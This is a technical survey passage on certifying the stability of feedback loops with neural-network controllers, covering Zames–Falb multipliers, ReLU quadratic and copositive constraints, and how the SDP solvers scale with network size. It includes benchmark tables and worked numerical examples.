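The inequality Σₖ w(k) Σⱼ mⱼs(k−j) ≥ 0 holds if mⱼ ≤ 0 for every j ≠ 0 and the sum of all mⱼ is at least zero.

The conditions on the weights make the left side a sum of the terms w(k)(s(k) − s(k−j)) and w(k)s(k) with nonnegative coefficients. These weights define a Zames–Falb multiplier. Zames and Falb published the continuous-time version in 1968, and Willems and Brockett published a discrete-time version the same year. The sector bound has m₀ = 1 and all other weights zero, and the off-by-one IQC has m₀ = 1 and m₁ = −1.

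If the activation function is odd, like tanh, the other weights can have either sign, as long as their absolute values add up to no more than m₀. This is because (−s, −w) is on the curve whenever (s, w) is, so one can also make comparisons with the mirrored point.

Negative values of j compare an output with later inputs. Control theorists call such a multiplier acausal, but the filter does not need to predict anything because it stores w(k) and multiplies it by s(k+1) one step later. Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021) prove in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* that these constraints are also hard, which lets them use the constraints in a local certificate.

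There is little point in looking for a wider class of this kind. Carrasco, Heath and colleagues (2018) note in *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* that in discrete time the conditions on the weights are necessary as well as sufficient, so any multiplier outside the class fails for some nondecreasing function. They also show that finite-memory filters are enough, because a sufficiently long one can replace any infinite-memory multiplier.

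In terms of frequencies, a loop with v = −G(z)w is stable for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 if G is stable and

Re{ M(z)(1 + G(z)) } > 0 for all |z| = 1, where M(z) = Σ mⱼz⁻ʲ.

With M = 1, this is the circle criterion, the classical frequency-domain test for sector-bounded nonlinearities. It fails if 1 + G has a phase of 110 degrees at some frequency, because the real part is then negative. A multiplier with a phase of −30 degrees at that frequency reduces the total phase to 80 degrees, which makes the real part positive. The limits on the weights keep the phase of M between −90 and 90 degrees.

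A benchmark of Carrasco and colleagues, which later papers on ReLU reuse, shows how much this can matter. It amounts to one neuron in the loop

v(k+1) = 0.5v(k) − α(2w(k) + 0.92w(k−1)),

and the question is how large α can be. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, list the known answers. The circle criterion certifies the loop up to α = 0.651 and the best Zames–Falb multiplier up to 1.087. No test for the whole class of slope-restricted functions can do better, because the linear function w = v makes the loop unstable at 1.087.

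For the car, looking further than the previous step brought almost nothing. Pauli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a systematic search for the best box:

| Constraints on each neuron | Smallest trace of P_x | Largest feasible box | Time to solve the SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector bound | 3.842 | 0.67 | 0.9 s |
| Also one step back | 2.726 | 1.47 | 124 s |
| Also one step forward | 2.696 | 1.51 | 2,095 s |

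The off-by-one IQC, in the second row, reduced the trace by 29 percent with two minutes of computation. Adding the comparison with the next step reduced the trace by another 1 percent, but the solver then needed 35 minutes.

### Comparing neurons with each other

If a layer applies the same function to every neuron, the input-output pairs of any two neurons i and j also lie on the same graph, so (wᵢ − wⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) ≥ 0. Because they share a function, two neurons with the same input must have the same output, whereas the sector bounds would allow one output to be zero and the other nonzero.

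Adding up such inequalities for all pairs, together with the sector bounds, leads to

wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0,

where Q has no positive entries off its diagonal and no negative row or column sums. Matrices with these properties are called doubly hyperdominant. Each off-diagonal entry is the multiplier for one pair of neurons, up to its sign. As Vahedi Noori and colleagues explain, these matrices give the largest class of quadratic constraints that holds for every slope-restricted function through zero. Pauli and colleagues combine them with shifts in time by replacing each weight mⱼ with a matrix, so a neuron's output can be compared with any neuron's s at any step in the filter's memory.

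These inequalities avoid the error in LipSDP's faulty multipliers because v and w are actual inputs and outputs, not changes from different starting points.

Biases bring the same problem back, because the proof then works with deviations from each neuron's equilibrium input vᵢ*. The relevant function is

φᵢ(ṽ) = tanh(ṽ + vᵢ*) − tanh(vᵢ*),

which differs from neuron to neuron. Take one neuron with v* = 0 and another with v* = 1, and increase both inputs by 1. The first output rises by 0.76 and the second by only 0.20. The linked inequality would require −(0.76 − 0.20)² ≥ 0, which is false.

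Comparing the original values instead of the deviations generally doesn't work, because the resulting expression contains constants and is generally positive at the equilibrium, where the change in V is zero. Adding a positive multiple of it makes the required strict decrease impossible to prove. A neuron can still be compared with its own past, because the shifted function is the same at every step. However, the shifted function is no longer odd, so positive weights at nonzero time shifts are not allowed.

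To test how much linking neurons helps in a network without biases, Pauli and colleagues trained a network with two layers of five tanh neurons to imitate model predictive control of a linearized pendulum. Comparing each neuron with itself at neighboring time steps hardly changed the certified ellipse, but linking the neurons within each layer, or all ten of them, made it clearly larger. For the car, they used no links between neurons, and the improvement came from comparing each neuron with its own past.

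The pendulum gains from linking neurons are sound only if the linked neurons had common slope limits. The theorem of Pauli and colleagues lets every neuron have its own limits, but the linked inequality can fail when linked neurons have different ones. For example, a tanh neuron with limits 0.78 and 1 at input 0.5 and another with limits 0 and 1 at input 0.3 both respect their limits. But once 0.78v is subtracted from the first output and nothing from the second, the first neuron has the larger s and the smaller adjusted output, which violates the inequality. Using the widest limits in each linked group is always safe.

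### Full-block multipliers

Products of signals from different neurons can also be useful when the neurons are not identical. Write the outputs as w = Δv, where Δ is a diagonal matrix and each entry lies between the sector limits αᵢ and βᵢ. The full-block circle criterion allows any symmetric matrix Π that satisfies

[I ; Δ]ᵀ Π [I ; Δ] ≽ 0 for every such Δ.

Each of these matrices gives a valid quadratic constraint on v and w. With one multiplier per neuron, all four blocks of Π are diagonal. A full matrix can also weight products of signals from different neurons, such as v₁w₂ or w₁w₂. The resulting constraint relies only on the sector of each neuron, so it still holds when the neurons have biases.

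The condition has to hold for infinitely many matrices Δ. If the lower right block of Π is negative semidefinite, the expression is concave in Δ, so it is enough to check the 2ⁿ corners where every entry is at one of its limits, though with 64 neurons there are still far too many corners to check.

The Yakubovich criterion includes the slope restriction through the additional equation w(k) − w(k−1) = Δ′(v(k) − v(k−1)), where the entries of Δ′ lie between the slope limits. Pauli and colleagues collect the inputs, the outputs and their changes in one vector and weight all the pairwise products of its entries with a single matrix. The resulting inequality holds at every time step, whereas the off-by-one IQC only constrains the sum over time steps. Their experiments used only diagonal sector multipliers and Zames–Falb multipliers, so they don't show how much the full matrices help in practice.

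### What is special about ReLU

ReLU satisfies much stronger conditions than a slope restriction. Let p = w − v, which for a ReLU neuron equals ReLU(−v). Then:

- The output is never negative: w ≥ 0.
- The output is never less than the input: p ≥ 0.
- At least one of the two is zero: wp = 0.
- Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

The product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative, so any two neurons i and j satisfy

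wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0,  pᵢpⱼ ≥ 0,  wᵢpⱼ ≥ 0.

Each product can have its own nonnegative multiplier. The multiplier for wᵢpᵢ can even be negative, because that product is always zero. The slope restriction adds nothing to these facts, since for ReLU

(wᵢ − wⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) = wᵢpⱼ + wⱼpᵢ.

These products make it possible to certify bias-free ReLU networks on unstable plants, where sector bounds fail because they allow every output to be zero. Take

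x⁺ = 1.2x + u,  u = −0.8(w₁ − w₂),  w₁ = ReLU(x),  w₂ = ReLU(−x).

Here p₁ = w₁ − x and p₂ = w₂ + x. If both outputs were zero, p₁p₂ would be −x², which is negative for every x other than zero. The constraint p₁p₂ ≥ 0 thus excludes exactly the case that defeats the sector test. Multiplying out also gives

(w₁ − w₂ − x)² + p₁p₂ + w₁w₂ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ = 0.

No term on the left can be negative, so all of them are zero and w₁ − w₂ = x. The quadratic constraints alone imply that the loop is x⁺ = 0.4x. Both inequalities in this argument link the two neurons.

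The fourth fact, positive scaling, is that multiplying each neuron's input and output by its own positive factor turns any valid constraint into another valid one. For example, (aw₁ − bw₂)(as₁ − bs₂) ≥ 0 holds for all positive a and b. Vahedi Noori and colleagues point out that this enlarges the class of slope constraints but adds nothing to the full set of products, since a scaled product is the same product with a different multiplier.

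If the plant is linear and the ReLU network has no biases, the whole loop also scales, so doubling the starting state doubles the entire trajectory. A loop that converges from a small ball around zero therefore converges from everywhere. Richardson, Turner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Strengthened stability analysis of discrete-time Lurie systems involving ReLU neural networks* that if zero is the only equilibrium, it is either globally stable or unstable, so there is no need to search for a box or a region of attraction.

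Biases change this too. A ReLU neuron with input v* = 1 at equilibrium is linear until its input falls by 1, so for smaller deviations its local sector is the single line of slope 1. If the input can deviate by 2 in either direction, the sector is [0.5, 1]. The local sector test then works as it does for tanh, but the facts above no longer hold for deviations from equilibrium.

### From nonnegative signals to better criteria

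Ebihara, Waki and colleagues improved the small-gain test in 2021 by using the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. If a ReLU network drives the plant directly with these outputs, the test only needs the plant's gain for nonnegative inputs. For example, the plant x⁺ = −0.5x + u has a gain of 2, which it approaches for inputs that alternate between 1 and −1. The worst nonnegative input alternates between 1 and 0, which gives a gain of √(20/9), or about 1.49. With the controller u = k ReLU(x), the small-gain limit on k rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The true limit is 1.5, so the improved test, which still reduces the plant to one number, remains conservative.

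Inequalities on products between neurons capture more information about the activation functions. *Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria for the stability analysis of feedback systems* (Richardson, Turner and Gunn, 2023) adds wᵢpⱼ ≥ 0 and wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0 to the circle criterion in continuous time. V is still quadratic and the condition is still an LMI, but the solver can choose from more multipliers.

Richardson and colleagues also strengthened the Popov criterion, in which V includes the area under each activation function. For ReLU this area is w²/2. Their version adds squares of ReLU functions of any linear combinations of the neurons' inputs, so V can have a different quadratic shape in different parts of the state space. If these combinations are left as unknowns, the condition contains products of unknowns and is no longer an LMI, so they fix some of the unknowns in advance. The criterion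 also requires that no neuron's input depend directly on another neuron's output, which excludes controllers with more than one hidden layer.

### Copositive matrices and the complete set

A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every vector x without negative entries. This is weaker than being positive semidefinite, which requires xᵀQx ≥ 0 for all vectors. For example, Q = [0, 1 ; 1, 0] is copositive but not positive semidefinite, because xᵀQx = 2x₁x₂ is negative for x = (1, −1) but never for a nonnegative vector.

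For a layer of ReLU neurons, the values of p and w together form a nonnegative vector, so any copositive matrix gives a valid constraint on them. Ebihara and colleagues introduced copositive multipliers for recurrent networks. These multipliers include all the pairwise products above, because a matrix without negative entries is copositive.

In their work on complete sets of constraints, Vahedi Noori and colleagues asked which quadratic constraints hold for n ReLU neurons at a single time step. Fix which neurons are on and which are off. Let D be the diagonal matrix with +1 for each neuron that is on and −1 for each one that is off, and let a be the vector of absolute values of the inputs. Then

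v = Da and w = ½(I + D)a.

Substituting these into a quadratic form in v and w with matrix M gives aᵀM_D a, where M_D depends on M and D. Since a can be any nonnegative vector, the constraint is valid for this pattern exactly when M_D is copositive. There are 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, so M is valid for ReLU exactly when all 2ⁿ matrices M_D are copositive.

Only ReLU and its flipped version, −ReLU(−v), satisfy every constraint in this set. No quadratic constraint can distinguish the two, because a quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w). Quadratic inequalities at a single time step therefore can't describe ReLU any more tightly.

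The full set is hard to use. There are four conditions for two neurons and 1,024 for ten, and checking even one matrix for copositivity is co-NP-complete, so an efficient method for large matrices is unlikely to exist. The usual substitute requires M_D to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries, which an SDP can enforce. This substitute is exact for matrices up to 4 × 4 but excludes some copositive matrices of size 5 × 5 and larger.

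In a 2024 example with four states and four ReLU neurons, Vahedi Noori and colleagues multiplied the effect of the neurons by a factor α and increased α until the test failed. The test succeeded up to α = 0.699 with single copositive matrices and the relation wp = 0, and up to α = 1.10 with the complete set. Computing 20 gain bounds took 17.5 seconds with the smaller set and 22.1 seconds with the complete one, and this difference would grow quickly with more neurons.

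### ReLU constraints with memory

The output of a ReLU neuron is nonnegative at every step, so the products can also involve different times, such as w(k)w(k−1) ≥ 0 and w(k)p(k−2) ≥ 0. There are two ways to add these inequalities to a stability test.

In 2024 Vahedi Noori and colleagues used lifting, which treats N time steps as one long step. Each neuron then appears N times, and the constraints between identical neurons link the time steps. V has to decrease only from the start of each long step to its end. For a two-neuron network with four states, increasing N from one to six reduced the bound on the gain from 7.56 to 3.13 with the ReLU products, and from 34.4 to 4.26 with slope constraints alone.

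More recent work stores past inputs and outputs in a filter, as with the Zames–Falb multipliers, and lets V depend on these stored values. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops these dynamic constraints for a single ReLU neuron and proves they include every Zames–Falb constraint for slopes between 0 and 1.

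On the earlier benchmark with the factor α, the largest certified α rose from 0.65 to 1.46, 169.7 and 221.2 as the horizon grew from 1 to 4. Filters of the same length that used only the slope restriction certified no α above 0.91, and lifting over four steps with the ReLU products certified α up to 2.2.

With ReLU, the loop is stable for every positive α, so these numbers are plausible even though they exceed the limit of 1.087 for linear functions. Once v is negative, w is zero and v halves at each step. If α is large, a positive v becomes negative right away, and if α is small, v shrinks even while it stays positive. The slope restriction can't capture this because it also allows w = v, which feeds negative values back into the loop.

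Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, extended the filters to several neurons, with products between any two neurons at different times. Their test example has two ReLU neurons, four plant states, two disturbances and one output, which is the output of the first neuron. The table gives upper bounds on the gain from the disturbances to that output, with the average solution time in parentheses:

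| Steps of memory | ReLU constraints | Slope restriction only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.017 (0.46 s) | 14.22 (0.39 s) |
| 1 | 1.554 (0.62 s) | 1.787 (0.40 s) |
| 2 | 1.300 (0.90 s) | 1.698 (0.57 s) |
| 3 | 1.136 (1.34 s) | 1.698 (0.76 s) |

Most of the improvement comes from the first step of memory. Without memory, the ReLU products reduce the bound from 14.22 to 4.017. With one step, the two bounds are only 15 percent apart. After two steps, more memory no longer improves the bound from the slope constraints, while the ReLU bound keeps falling. Lifting was much less effective, with corresponding ReLU bounds of 4.017, 3.761, 3.410 and 2.357.

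The last ReLU bound, 1.136, is at most 14 percent too high, because the true gain is at least 1. If the first disturbance is a single pulse of size 1, the first neuron immediately outputs 1. The plant then makes both neurons' inputs negative or zero, so they output zero from then on.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that more memory never makes the best bound worse, because the solver can always set the extra multipliers to zero. They call the network a simple academic example, and it has two neurons, compared with 64 in the car's controller. Even at this size, solving took nearly three times as long with three steps of memory as with none.

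## How the computation grows with the network

The car's controller has 64 neurons. Reinforcement learning often uses bigger networks, commonly with two layers of 256 neurons, or 512 in total. Whether a solver can handle such a network depends mostly on the number of unknowns in the SDP, which come from the multipliers and the Lyapunov matrix P.

### Counting the unknowns

Pauli and colleagues count the multipliers for each family of constraints as a function of the number of neurons, n. The Zames–Falb rows below are for constraints that compare each output with signals from the same step, the previous step and the next step.

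| Constraints on the neurons | Multipliers | n = 64 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector bounds, diagonal | n | 64 | 512 |
| Zames–Falb, each neuron by itself | 3n | 192 | 1,536 |
| Zames–Falb, linked within two equal layers | 1.5n² | 6,144 | 393,216 |
| Zames–Falb, all neurons linked | 3n² | 12,288 | 786,432 |
| Full-block circle criterion | n(2n + 1) | 8,256 | 524,800 |
| Combined circle and Yakubovich | 2n(4n + 1) | 32,896 | 2,098,176 |

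Going from 64 to 512 neurons multiplies the diagonal counts by 8 and the others by about 64. For the last two rows, the work grows even faster than the counts because the number of corner conditions also grows. The full-block circle criterion has 2ⁿ of these conditions and the combined family has 4ⁿ, unless they are replaced with a stricter but simpler condition.

With sector bounds alone, the size of P depends only on the plant. For a plant with four states, P has 10 distinct entries, however large the network is. Filters make P larger by adding a row and column for every number they store. For a network with n neurons, a filter that reaches ℓ steps back and ℓ steps forward stores up to 2ℓn numbers. With four plant states and ℓ = 1, P grows from 10 distinct entries to up to 8,778 for 64 neurons and 528,906 for 512.

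In the car experiment, the SDP had 98 unknowns with sector bounds, 2,754 with one step back and 9,442 with one step forward as well. These totals are exact if P has 7, 71 and 135 rows and there are six unknowns besides P and the multipliers. The car has four states, and the other three rows in the smallest P presumably belong to the description of the actuator error. In the largest case, P then accounts for 9,180 of the 9,442 unknowns. The Zames–Falb multipliers add few unknowns, and nearly all the growth comes from letting V depend on the neurons' past.

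V can also have many coefficients without any memory. *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that touch their surroundings. A contact force and the gap to the surface are both nonnegative, and at least one of them is zero. A ReLU neuron's output w and the difference w − v satisfy the same conditions, so one set of equations can describe both the contacts and the network. The paper's V is quadratic in the state, the contact forces and the neurons' outputs together, so it can have a different shape for each pattern of active neurons. With four states and no contacts, this V has up to 2,415 coefficients for 64 neurons and up to 133,903 for 512 neurons.

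### Why the solvers slow down

The usual SDP solvers are interior-point methods. They move through the inside of the feasible set and solve a system of linear equations at every step, with one equation per unknown. This system is generally dense even if the original matrices are sparse. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) give the amount of computation as proportional to A³ + A²B² for a matrix inequality of size A with B unknowns.

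For the stability test, A is about the number of rows of P plus the number of neurons. With sector bounds, both A and B grow in proportion to n, so the cost grows like n⁴. With memory, B grows like n² and the cost like n⁶. Scaling up the times that Pauli and colleagues measured on a notebook computer in 2021 gives:

| Constraints on each neuron | Time, 64 neurons | Unknowns, 512 neurons | Extrapolated time |
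|---|---|---|---|
| Sector bound | 0.9 s | 546 | 24 minutes |
| Also one step back | 124 s | 136,482 | 7 months |
| Also one step forward | 2,095 s | 534,050 | 13 years |

The last column is only a rough guide. Between the first two rows at 64 neurons, the formula predicts an increase by a factor of 2,900, but the measured time rose by a factor of 141, probably because fixed overhead takes up most of the time on small problems. Between the second and third rows, the formula predicts a factor of 26, and the measured factor was 17.

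Memory is a firmer limit because the dense system for 534,050 unknowns takes more than a terabyte, even if the solver stores only half of the symmetric matrix.

Finding the best box takes trial and error, so engineers also have to run the solver more than once. Trying twenty box sizes at 2,095 seconds each takes almost 12 hours. This computation happens before the controller is used, so it limits which controllers engineers can certify but doesn't slow down the running machine.

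### How large a network can have its Lipschitz constant bounded

Most of the work on scaling concerns an easier problem, bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network outside any loop. LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron has about as many unknowns as neurons. For l layers of m neurons, the cost formula gives l⁴m⁴. (In a later paper, Xu and Sivaranjani describe the growth with depth as exponential, but their own formula makes it a fourth power.)

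Using one multiplier per layer reduces the number of unknowns to about l, which makes the solver faster but the bound looser. One can also split the network, as Fazlyab and colleagues did when they cut deep networks into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds. Multiplying them loosens the overall bound for the same reason that the product of the layers' norms is loose.

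In LipSDP's matrix, each layer interacts only with the layers before and after it, so all the nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal or next to it. Xue and colleagues use chordal decomposition, which relies on a theorem about such sparse matrices, to replace the single large inequality with a set of small ones, each covering two neighboring layers. They prove that the optimal bound is unchanged. For 50 layers of 50 neurons, each small inequality involves a matrix with about 100 rows instead of 2,500.

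In their 2022 experiments this was much faster for networks deeper than about 20 layers, but not necessarily for those with 10 or fewer, where setting up the extra constraints took more time than it saved. They also reported much tighter bounds from adding multipliers for pairs of neurons. Those bounds are unreliable because they use LipSDP's faulty multipliers, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

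Another approach avoids the large linear system. A symmetric matrix M satisfies M ≼ 0 exactly when its largest eigenvalue is at most zero, so one can add a penalty on that eigenvalue to the objective and improve the multipliers by gradient steps. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes one such reformulation, EP-LipSDP, which has the same optimal bound as LipSDP and needs far less memory. But gradient methods may stop far from the optimum. Wang, Hu and colleagues published LipDiff, an eigenvalue-based method, in 2024. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran it on deep random networks, its bounds were often worse than the product of norms.

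### One layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani's own method, ECLipsE, eliminates the layers from LipSDP's matrix one by one. Starting from M₀ = I, it computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Fᵢ Λᵢ, with Fᵢ = Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ,

where Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i and Λᵢ the diagonal matrix of its multipliers. If every Mᵢ is positive definite, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of F at the output layer is a Lipschitz bound.

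For given multipliers, ECLipsE's layer-by-layer conditions are exactly equivalent to LipSDP's. ECLipsE's bound is looser because it chooses the multipliers in order, finding each Λᵢ with a small SDP that accounts for only the next layer, while LipSDP chooses them all together. Choosing them in order reduces the computation to l·m⁴, which is linear in depth.

ECLipsE-Fast needs no SDP. It sets Λᵢ = (2/σ)I, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of Fᵢ. In a direction where Fᵢ has eigenvalue f, Mᵢ has eigenvalue 2/σ − f/σ², which is at least 1/σ. The next F is therefore at most σWᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ, so its largest eigenvalue grows by a factor of at most the squared norm of Wᵢ₊₁. The final bound can't exceed the product of the weight matrices' norms, and any improvement on that product comes from the directions where f is smaller than σ. The computation scales as l·m³.

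The next table shows the 2024 results for random ReLU networks with 80 neurons per layer, with bounds given as fractions of the product of norms. The time limit was 15 minutes. LipDiff ran on two data-center GPUs, and the other methods ran on a laptop.

| Method | Bound, 20 layers | Time | Bound, 50 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 0.765 | 303 s | none | over 15 min |
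| ECLipsE | 0.765 | 28 s | 0.670 | 82 s |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 0.878 | 125 s | none | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.881 | 0.05 s | 0.823 | 0.09 s |
| LipDiff | 1.72 | 22 s | over 5 | 178 s |

Choosing the multipliers in order cost almost nothing here, since ECLipsE's bound for 20 layers is within 0.1 percent of LipSDP's.

Wide networks remain harder to handle than deep ones. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) reports finding no acceleration method that works well for networks that are both deep and wide. With 50 layers, ECLipsE took 23 minutes for 200 neurons per layer and exceeded a 30-minute limit for 300. Splitting LipSDP into smaller pieces took about as long at a width of 200 and gave a bound 1.5 percent looser. ECLipsE-Fast handled 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in 15.6 seconds, but its bound was 91 percent of the product of norms, so most of the improvement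 over that product was lost. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes SDP-based methods as much less scalable than the product of norms.

Newer versions restrict the inputs to a region, which is a ball in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025). The diagonal entries of Fᵢ bound how far each neuron's input can move within the ball. This gives an interval for each neuron and tighter slope limits for the next step of the recursion. Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on random networks with up to 70 layers and 120 neurons per layer. On a network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, the local bound was more than ten million times smaller than the bound from split LipSDP.

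This factor mostly reflects how flat that random network is inside the ball, and it compares a local bound with a global one. A trained classifier gives a better idea of the benefit. For a classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, the average perturbation that provably leaves the classification unchanged was 6.1 times as large as when using the product of norms.

### Why this carries over only partly to closed loops

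The small-gain test needs only a Lipschitz bound from the network, so given that bound, it can handle a controller with 50,000 neurons. But it reduces the controller to one number. Jin and Lavaei's SDP does not grow with the network either.

Chordal decomposition helps less with tests that keep every weight, partly because controllers are shallow. In a closed loop, the plant's state x interacts with the first layer through the weights and with the last layer through the change in V, so the chain of layers becomes a ring. Adding x to every block makes chordal decomposition possible again, and it adds little computation if the plant has few states. But each block then contains x and two neighboring layers, so for a controller with two hidden layers, a single block covers the whole problem. Computing the Lipschitz constant was already fast for networks of this depth, since LipSDP took 9 seconds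 for two layers of 100 neurons.

Filters remove the sparsity because the matrix P links every stored number to every other. One could set most of the linking entries in P to zero, but this would rule out some of the Lyapunov functions that made the filters worthwhile.

The layer-by-layer methods have a different problem. They start from a known matrix, M₀ = I, and the unknown bound appears only at the last layer. In the stability test, the unknown P appears at both ends, so one would have to guess P before starting.

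A poor choice of multipliers also matters more in a stability test than in a Lipschitz bound. A Lipschitz bound always exists if L is large enough, so poor multipliers only make the bound looser. The stability test requires V to decrease and has no such number to increase, so an approximate solution that slightly violates the inequality doesn't prove stability. Xu and Sivaranjani can prove that each of their subproblems has a solution, but no such guarantee is possible for a loop that may be unstable.

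The intervals for the neurons do carry over, because the local sector test needs them too. In the earlier example, two first-layer neurons receive the same input within ±0.5, and a second-layer neuron adds their outputs with weights 1.5 and −1. Interval propagation gives ±1.155 for the second-layer neuron's input. For first-layer inputs within ±0.5, tanh has slopes between 0.786 and 1, so the best Lipschitz bound with one multiplier per neuron is 1.5 − 0.786 = 0.714. This bound gives an interval of ±0.357, much closer to the correct ±0.231, and raises the lower slope of the second-layer neuron's sector from 0.71 to 0.96.

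### The largest certified loops

The closed loops certified with a constraint on every neuron are much smaller than the networks above. These are the largest ones with known solution times from the work of Pauli, Zhang, Vahedi Noori and their colleagues:

| Closed loop | Neurons | Plant states | Constraints | Time per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in its lane (2021) | 64 tanh | 4 | Sector bounds | 0.9 s |
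| Car in its lane (2021) | 64 tanh | 4 | Also one step back and one forward | 2,095 s |
| Pendulum of uncertain length (2025) | 64 tanh | 2 | Sector bounds, ranges for A and B | 0.5 s |
| Recurrent network (2024) | 4 ReLU | 4 | Complete ReLU set | 1.1 s |
| Recurrent network (2026) | 2 ReLU | 4 | ReLU products, three steps of memory | 1.3 s |

Every loop in the table is a simulation or a numerical example, and none ran on hardware. Vahedi Noori and colleagues call their 2024 examples academic.

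The rows for the car and the pendulum use networks that Yin and colleagues trained in 2020, so the largest network in the table has not grown since then. This may be due more to researchers reusing benchmarks than to the limits of solvers, since extrapolation gives a time of less than half an hour for 512 neurons with sector bounds alone. The solver does limit network size when the constraints include memory or links between neurons.

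The larger networks are in studies whose certificates don't constrain each neuron. Zenati and colleagues use a 120-neuron network for a Mars lander, but they bound the deviation from a reference loop instead of proving stability.

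## How conservative the certificates are

When a solver finds no certificate, the loop may still be stable. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024) give an example with two states and five ReLU neurons in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*. A test that uses the slope restriction and links the neurons has no solution for this loop, but a test that uses products of nonnegative signals, such as wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0, proves that it is globally stable. When a test fails on a stable loop, the remedy depends on which part of the test is too loose.

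### Inequalities in place of the activation functions

For the loop x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.8 tanh(x), the local sector test certifies every starting state with |x| < 3.997. The same controller can be written with two tanh neurons that both receive x, as u = −0.8(3w₁ − 2w₂), where the outputs w₁ and w₂ both equal tanh(x). But the test bounds each output separately by the sector [α, 1], so it must also cover w₁ = αx with w₂ = x, which gives u = −0.8(3α − 2)x. The state then shrinks only if 3α − 2 > 0.25, or α > 0.75, which limits the certificate to |x| < 1.03.

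The certified interval shrinks by almost three quarters even though the controller hasn't changed. Linking the two neurons removes this shrinkage because it forces their outputs to be equal.

### Intervals that widen from layer to layer

Suppose every layer of a tanh network has two neurons and the weight matrix [0.6, 0.8 ; −0.8, 0.6], which rotates a vector without changing its length. Applying tanh to each entry never lengthens a vector, so if both first-layer inputs are within ±0.3, every input to a later layer is at most 0.3√2 ≈ 0.42 in magnitude.

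Interval propagation does not account for this. It multiplies the interval's half-width by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 at each layer, and tanh reduces the result only slightly. By the sixth layer the interval is ±0.96, and the lower slope of the sector is 0.78 instead of 0.94.

Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues compute tighter sectors by passing linear upper and lower bounds through the layers. These bounds retain each neuron's dependence on the network's input, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Splitting the input region into smaller pieces also tightens the sectors but requires more computation.

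### One quadratic function and its ellipsoid

A test can fail even if it describes the activation function perfectly. Take the loop

x⁺ = 0.25x − 2.25 ReLU(x).

In a loop with one state x, suppose a positive x moves to −2x and a negative x moves to x/4. From 1 the state goes to −2, −0.5 and −0.125, so the loop is globally stable. A quadratic Lyapunov function can't prove this, because with one state it must be a multiple of x², which quadruples on the first step. The function V = x² + 4 ReLU(x)² can, because it falls from 5 to 4 on that step and to 0.25 on the next. This is why tests for ReLU loops are much less conservative when V can depend on the neurons' outputs or on stored signals.

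The shape of the ellipsoid causes a separate loss, which grows with the number of states. For n independent copies of the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8 tanh(x), the true region of attraction is a cube, since each state only has to stay within its own limit. The largest ellipsoid in a cube is a ball, which fills 79 percent of it for two states, 31 percent for four and 0.25 percent for ten. A union of several ellipsoids can cover part of the region that a single ellipsoid misses.

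### Plants that cannot occur

Let a plant depend on one unknown parameter p between 0.2 and 0.8:

x⁺ = (1 + p)x + pu.

Suppose the network acts like u = −3x near the equilibrium. The loop is then x⁺ = (1 − 2p)x, whose factor lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so it is stable for every allowed p. A test that uses separate ranges for the coefficients of x and u must also cover the pair 1.8 and 0.2, which no value of p produces. That pair gives the unstable loop x⁺ = 1.2x, so the test fails.

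Jin and Lavaei's test has the same weakness on the controller's side, since it must cover an enlarged set of controllers.

### Dual LMIs that prove instability

Every LMI has a dual, another convex problem whose solutions show that the original one has none. Nishinaka and colleagues use the dual to find out whether a failed test was due to an unstable loop. They study continuous-time loops without biases,

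ẋ = Ax + Bw,  v = Cx + Dw,  w = ReLU(v),

in which the linear part is stable by itself. The original LMI searches for P and the multipliers of the ReLU products. The dual searches for a nonzero positive semidefinite matrix H with one row per state and per neuron. Exactly one of the two problems has a solution.

H can be written as a sum of matrices hhᵀ, where each vector h = (x, w) pairs a state with a set of neuron outputs. The dual conditions require that the ReLU relations hold for the sum and that no quadratic V has a negative total rate of change over the pairs. Individual pairs may violate the ReLU relations, so a solution generally proves nothing about the loop.

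If H has rank one, there is only a single pair (h₁, h₂), which must then satisfy the relations itself. This means that h₂ contains the true neuron outputs at the state h₁. The remaining condition becomes

Ah₁ + Bh₂ = λh₁ for some λ ≥ 0.

In a ReLU loop without biases, multiplying the state by a positive number multiplies its derivative by the same number, so the trajectory from h₁ is x(t) = e^(λt)h₁. This trajectory either stays at h₁ or moves away from the origin along a straight line, so the loop is not stable.

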